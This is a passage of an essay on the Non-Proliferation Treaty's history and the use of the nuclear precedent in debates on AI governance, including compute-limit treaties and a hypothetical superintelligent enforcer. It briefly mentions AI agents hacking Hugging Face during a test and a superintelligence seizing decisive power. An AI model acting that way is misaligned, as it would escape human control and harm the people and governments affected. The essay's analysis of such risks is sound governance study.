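Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union found that they both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, has these main terms:

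- Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. They are the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. They may not help others to get the bomb, but the treaty sets no date for giving up their own.
- All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.
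- Every member has an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.
- Every member must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament.
- A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The treaty came into force in 1970, and its members made it permanent in 1995.

Under the treaty, a government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare each plant's accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. Measurement error, which worried the UNAEC, is still a problem. If a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, 80 kilograms are in doubt. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb, so 80 kilograms could be enough for ten. Inspectors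 therefore have to rely on the seals and cameras as well as the accounts.

| Idea of 1946 | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| An international owner for dangerous plants | Governments and companies own them |
| Any national separation plant is a violation | A declared plant is legal if its purpose is peaceful |
| International inspectors | They work mainly at places the government has declared |
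| Majority votes in the control body | The IAEA's board decides most questions by majority |
| No veto over punishment | The board reports breaches to the Security Council, where the veto applies |
| Abolition of atomic bombs | The treaty requires negotiations but sets no date |

The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had rejected this kind of inspection as inadequate. As Fischer points out, the resulting system looks more like Gromyko's proposals of June 1947. Gromyko, however, would have sent inspectors to American and Soviet plants too.

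The United States could accept in 1968 the kind of imperfect inspection it had refused in 1947 because it was no longer being asked to disarm. The NPT left open the question of who should disarm first. In a disarmed world, a Soviet bomb that inspectors missed would have given Stalin an atomic monopoly. After 1968, the United States still had thousands of its own weapons if inspectors missed a bomb in a small country.

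### Nine nuclear states

At a press conference in March 1963, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four at the time. By 1975 China and India had also tested devices, and Israel probably had bombs, which made seven. Today there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

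NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the NPT and the controls around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Fischer was more cautious. In 1997 he estimated that 40 to 50 countries could make a simple bomb, and thought that their security needs would decide whether they did. Some, such as West Germany and Japan, had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally and strong reasons not to build bombs even without a treaty. But the treaty made it easier for a government to abstain, because inspectors gave it some assurance that its neighbours were abstaining too.

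India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so their bombs did not break the treaty. The best-known cases of cheating or suspected cheating by members are these:

| Country | What it hid | How others found out | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | Attempts to separate uranium-235 | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | UN inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | Plutonium | IAEA samples in 1992 | It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
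| Libya | Centrifuges and a bomb design bought on the black market | Western intelligence | It gave up the programme in 2003 |
| Syria | A reactor, very probably | Israeli intelligence | Israel bombed the site in 2007 |
| Iran | A separation plant and other nuclear work | An exile group, in 2002 | Sanctions, a 2015 agreement that the United States left in 2018, and Israeli and American attacks from 2025 |

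Routine safeguards gave the first clear warning in only one of these cases. Iraq did some of its secret work at a site that inspectors were visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but the NPT does not require countries to adopt it.

Iran's case comes closest to what the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants feared. Their rule would have made Iran's uranium enrichment plant a violation in itself. The NPT prohibited Iran from hiding nuclear work but allowed it to own the plant, so Iran could declare the plant, admit inspectors and insist that it only wanted fuel for power stations. Governments have argued about Iran's intentions for more than twenty years.

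The veto has caused some of the trouble Baruch predicted, especially when a small violator had a powerful ally. The Security Council did not impose sanctions on North Korea when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only after its missile and bomb tests in 2006. China and Russia then voted for a series of sanctions. But in March 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions.

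Diplomats designed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran so that no veto could block the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China refused to accept the result.

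### The size of the arsenals

The NPT did little to limit the countries that already had bombs. The world had nine warheads in 1946. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the number peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen by 83 per cent, to 12,187, at the beginning of 2026.

Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended. Better relations between Washington and Moscow came before the largest cuts, whereas the campaigners of the 1940s had hoped that control of the bomb would bring the two rivals together. Fischer drew a similar lesson from Eisenhower's fuel bank, concluding that no technical arrangement could make the two governments shrink their arsenals until they had decided to.

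The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Military stockpiles hold about 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). China has about 620 and is adding to them faster than any other country. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI expects the world total to start rising in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

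### The treaties in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so verification had failed well before the limits ended.

Moscow offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. At the end of September there were still no negotiations on a replacement, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says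 US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that statement does not limit any weapons.

The NPT remains in force, with 190 members according to *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026). Its members meet roughly every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the main obstacle was a dispute between the United States and Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear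 weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw that there was no consensus and never put the draft forward.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that NPT review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that the conference might have failed even if Iran had not been an issue, because the five nuclear-weapon states had together forced out language asking them to begin disarmament negotiations. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, reports that states were still divided six months later over disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.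 The next review conference is due in 2031.

Countries remain bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty when a review conference fails, and IAEA inspectors can keep working without the conference's approval. The greater danger is that countries without nuclear weapons will stop believing that the five recognized nuclear powers will ever honor their commitment to pursue disarmament.

### Success or luck?

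One reading of this history is that the campaigners were wrong and partial measures were enough. Fear of retaliation kept the nuclear powers from attacking one another with nuclear weapons, and the NPT kept the number of nuclear powers small. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, and neither used the bomb. SIPRI notes that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, yet both governments took steps to avoid escalation.

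The other reading is that the world has been lucky. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. Better treaties might have made such situations rarer, but in both cases the outcome depended a good deal on which officers were present.

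In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney develops the federalists' side of the argument. He agrees that nuclear weapons have made it too dangerous for states to live without a common restraint, but he does not want a conventional world state, which could itself become a tyranny. He would instead have states bind one another through much deeper arms control. Federalists can add that the danger returns every year, so a system that has worked for eighty years may still fail.

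The absence of nuclear war since 1945 cannot settle the dispute. As an illustration, suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year, independent of earlier years. The chance of getting through eighty years without one is then 0.99^80, or about 45 per cent.

| Assumed chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of eighty years without one |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
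| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record is therefore strong evidence against a 10 per cent annual risk of war, but only weak evidence about the smaller risks. Someone who initially thought 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent equally plausible should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. The real risk has also varied, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in most years since.

A world government might not have been safer, even if the risk of nuclear war has been high, because the attempt to create one might itself have led to war. But at a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war in the next eighty years would be about 55 per cent.

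## How the precedent is used in arguments about artificial intelligence

People who worry about advanced AI have drawn on the events of 1946 for several purposes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the American atomic monopoly to consider machines far more capable than people. He asked what a country or company would do if its AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. It might use that lead to create a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top.

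Bostrom thought the United States might have kept other countries from getting the bomb in two ways before 1949. It could have threatened or attacked their bomb programmes, as Russell and others proposed, or it could have used its own bombs as leverage to negotiate a United Nations with an atomic monopoly and no veto. He treated the Baruch Plan as a version of the second approach. He also noted that people with a decisive lead might not use it, because they may dislike enormous gambles, have moral objections to starting a war, or not trust one another with the power afterwards. A superintelligent machine pursuing its own goals might have none of these reasons for restraint.

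American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is weak evidence about what a government with a decisive lead would do. The United States probably never had such a lead in those years, because it was short of both bombs and information about targets.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw lessons mostly about how governments make policy. After a shock, a proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy, but some of its supporters will be cynical and the support may not last. A scheme probably needs the backing of people who think mainly about national power. Technical experts can shape it, though opponents will call them naive about politics. A government that tries to cooperate may lose time, secrets or diplomatic position if the attempt fails.

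*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. Some borrow a whole institution. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control, and O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name and structure from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, shows what will not work, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying the Baruch Plan, but the plan's history shows only that a government once made such an offer. People who cite it to make a treaty respectable still need other grounds for thinking that one could work.

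The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI uses the original plan as a model. Its president, Rufo Guerreschi, formed it in July 2024 and wants Trump and Xi to lead a treaty that would prevent superintelligence and serious misuse of AI without creating an authoritarian world power. One of its ten member organisations is a working group of the World Federalist Movement, which began at Montreux in 1947. The coalition profiles people who might influence Trump, such as JD Vance and Sam Altman, and tries to meet them. Like Stimson in 1945, Guerreschi thinks that the strongest powers have to agree among themselves first.

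He cites 77 per cent support among American voters for a strong international AI treaty. The federalists also had majorities in the polls, but Congress did not pass even their non-binding resolution. He also lists well-known people outside his coalition who have called for the Baruch model or referred to it. Their degree of support varies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the plan "an important avenue to explore", whereas Bostrom uses it in his book as a historical example.

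### Two detailed designs

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants a long halt to the development of superintelligence, published the text of a possible treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model. They measure this by the total number of arithmetic operations:

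- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, the agreement would ban training altogether.

The ban would start well below the amount of computation companies already use to train models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

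The limit works like the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants' "red light". An inspector who found a training run above it would not have to determine what the developer meant to do with the model. But a training run is much easier to hide than a plant like those at Oak Ridge. As a rough illustration, a chip that performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁴, but a thousand of them would need about 12 days and would fit in a small building.

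Governments would therefore have to find nearly all the advanced chips before they could rely on the limit. Scher and colleagues propose finding them through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections. Owners would move their chips into monitored facilities, and officials would track new ones from the factory.

They would also restrict research, because better methods let a developer do more with the same chips. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after ten years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes about 10²⁷. The limit has the same weakness as denaturing, which the consultants of 1946 could vouch for only against the methods known at the time. Enforcing the research ban would mean interviewing scientists about their work, and the consultants had expected people to find such checks obnoxious.

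An Executive Council, at first with only the United States and China as members, would govern the agreement, and each of the two would do much of the checking on the other itself. A country that broke the rules would face sanctions, visa bans and a cut-off of chips, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt its AI development. This avoids the Soviet complaint of 1946, since neither member of a two-country council can outvote the other. For the same reason, the council could hardly punish either of them. If one cheated, the other would have to act alone, as Acheson expected would happen under the Baruch Plan whatever the Security Council decided.

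*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, presents its recommendation, "Plan A", as a story about the future. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that slows AI development without stopping it and delays superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public, so that governments can see what every company is doing, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

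The countries also enter what Larsen and colleagues call "mutually assured compute destruction". The name adapts the Cold War idea of mutually assured destruction, with computers as the targets instead of cities. A government that considered breaking the deal would have to expect to lose the computers it needed.

### Do they solve the problem of stages?

The order of steps should be easier to arrange than in 1946 because neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Both governments would be giving up much the same thing at the same time. Chips also come in very large numbers, so the two sides could bring them under monitoring in matching batches, and either could stop if the other did. The first atomic bomb could not be divided this way.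 The proposed treaty includes a plan for reaching the full agreement in steps.

It is still hard for governments to exchange information a little at a time. Once a government has disclosed the locations of its data centres, it cannot take that information back, and it would help anyone planning to attack them. Scher and colleagues admit that verification might leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

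Plan A addresses Wallace's complaint about Baruch's terms, because the leading country would share its knowledge instead of keeping its advantage until the end. This shifts the risk to the United States. If China read the American research and then withdrew, the Americans could not take that knowledge back and would have to rely on the threat to Chinese computers. In 1946 the American government would not take that kind of risk even in sharing industrial methods.

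### How far the comparison holds

Governments owned every atomic plant in 1946, but private companies develop most advanced AI. The US government would have to control its own companies before it could promise anything to China. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the UN Security Council in person in September 2026. They asked for international cooperation and common standards for testing. Nobody outside government had comparable standing in the atomic talks, where even Oppenheimer could only advise.

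AI is also already a large part of the economy. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants could propose an international owner for atomic power because nobody had built an atomic power station, so few investors or customers stood to lose anything. A similar authority for AI would have to take over working businesses. The two new designs instead let governments and companies keep their facilities and rely on monitoring them, which is closer to Gromyko's 1947 proposals than to Baruch's.

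Many writers compare chips with uranium, because a country needs a lot of them to train advanced models and can't easily make its own. Chips are easier to control in one way, because a few companies make the most advanced ones and keep records of their customers, whereas uranium turned up in places where nobody had expected it. But the same chip can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, so inspectors have to know what a chip is being used for as well as where it is. A fixed number of chips can also produce more capable models as methods improve, whereas uranium's properties don't change.

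People also disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all. After Hiroshima, the atomic bomb's destructive power was clear, and people argued about whether governments would use more of them. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put at least a 10 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. A government that accepts a lower figure will see less reason to open its data centres to a rival.

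AI has not had an event comparable to Hiroshima, as Zaidi and Dafoe pointed out in 2021. The closest may be an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Aguirre reports that a UN-backed scientific panel then warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. No treaty followed, and a worse disaster would probably not produce one either, because Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement. It prompted the campaign for international control, but also Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb.

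The most serious difference, in my view, is that nobody can see where the advantage of leading in AI would stop. A country that can strike back with nuclear weapons after any attack gains little from having more of them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries out. They doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers have a similar idea of what stability would mean. Plan A's threat to destroy computers is an attempt to create that vulnerability deliberately. Hendrycks and colleagues propose something similar under the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

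Some of the differences make agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and that their interests are less completely opposed. Five years ago, they also described AI as more open than atomic research. But according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, OpenAI and Anthropic now have unreleased models that some employees reportedly consider too powerful to launch safely, so an inspector today would need access to secret models as well as to chips.

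### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The American and Chinese governments are not negotiating over anything like an Atomic Development Authority. In 2026 they agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year suspension. When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he said AI must develop "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Two days before that, during the week of the UN General Assembly, he had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

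The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments confirmed the channel but that there were no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, continued to call it AI in *Urgent* (2026).

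Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Because nobody can check the promise, it is closer to Gromyko's first draft than to Baruch's plan.

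Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The limits would complicate any treaty that relied on tracking chips, since China would probably want them lifted before it revealed where its chips were, and the Americans would probably want China to reveal this first.

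Chinese officials also have reason to suspect the motives behind such a treaty. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a warning from a social media account linked to Chinese state television that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise, though the column quotes no official. Molotov made much the same accusation about the Baruch Plan.

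Most outside observers expected little from these meetings. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, saw little hope of a deal before the September summit. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, thought that neither country was ready to slow down but that both had plenty to discuss. Thorbecke argued against a package deal and wanted each side to understand the other's fears well enough that suspicion would not become an excuse for recklessness. Even Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They wrote it so that governments would have a text ready if that changed.

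### Could a superintelligence enforce the agreement?

A very capable AI system might do some of the work that the planners of 1946 could not find people to do. It could examine satellite pictures, power records and the activity of millions of chips without getting tired or needing to be recruited. More importantly, it might inspect everything and report only whether a country was cheating.

That would address the transparency–security trade-off directly. In the earlier invented example, deterring cheating required an openness of 0.6, which did the host 36 units of harm, but the agreement was worth only 25 to it. If an automated inspector revealed only its verdict, and this cut the harm to a tenth, the host would lose 3.6 and could accept. This is close to the perfect inspection in Coe and Vaynman's model, where agreement is always possible.

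The host would still have to trust the inspector to keep its secrets. A Chinese official who suspected that an American-built system was passing information to Washington would count the full 36 again. Examining the system would not settle the matter because, as Scher and colleagues explain, nobody can yet say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice or how it will act in new situations. Skobeltsyn had the same doubt about human inspectors, because he expected the control organisation to be American in reality.

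An automatic enforcer might also make the threat of punishment more believable. Stalin could doubt that Americans would fight a war over a blocked inspection, but an automatic enforcer would not need the support of voters or allies. It might also have milder penalties available, such as switching off a violator's chips, and governments more readily believe a threat that is easy to carry out. But an enforcer that nobody can restrain is frightening if it makes mistakes, because a country it wrongly convicted would have no veto and perhaps no way to appeal.

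An enforcer strong enough to overrule the United States or China could also rule them. Whoever wrote its instructions would have the power of Bostrom's singleton. Larsen and colleagues warn that even if companies make superintelligent systems obedient, a tiny group or a single person could end up controlling them. Before anyone switched the enforcer on, governments would have to settle much the same argument that the world federalists had about seats and votes.

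They would also have to decide who built the enforcer. If the leading country built it alone, the others would have to let a rival's system into their data centres, or watch that rival gain a decisive lead while promising to share it. A joint project would be fairer, but the two governments would already have to trust each other with extremely dangerous research. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose could not use a superintelligent enforcer, because it would ban anyone from creating one. Less capable systems could still help by checking chip records or comparing power use with declared activity, while leaving decisions about punishment to governments.

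A weaker country that submitted to a superintelligent enforcer would be taking a greater risk than the Soviet Union would have taken by accepting the Baruch Plan in 1946. If the plan had gone wrong, Soviet troops could have taken back their mines, but a country under a superintelligent enforcer might have no way to withdraw.
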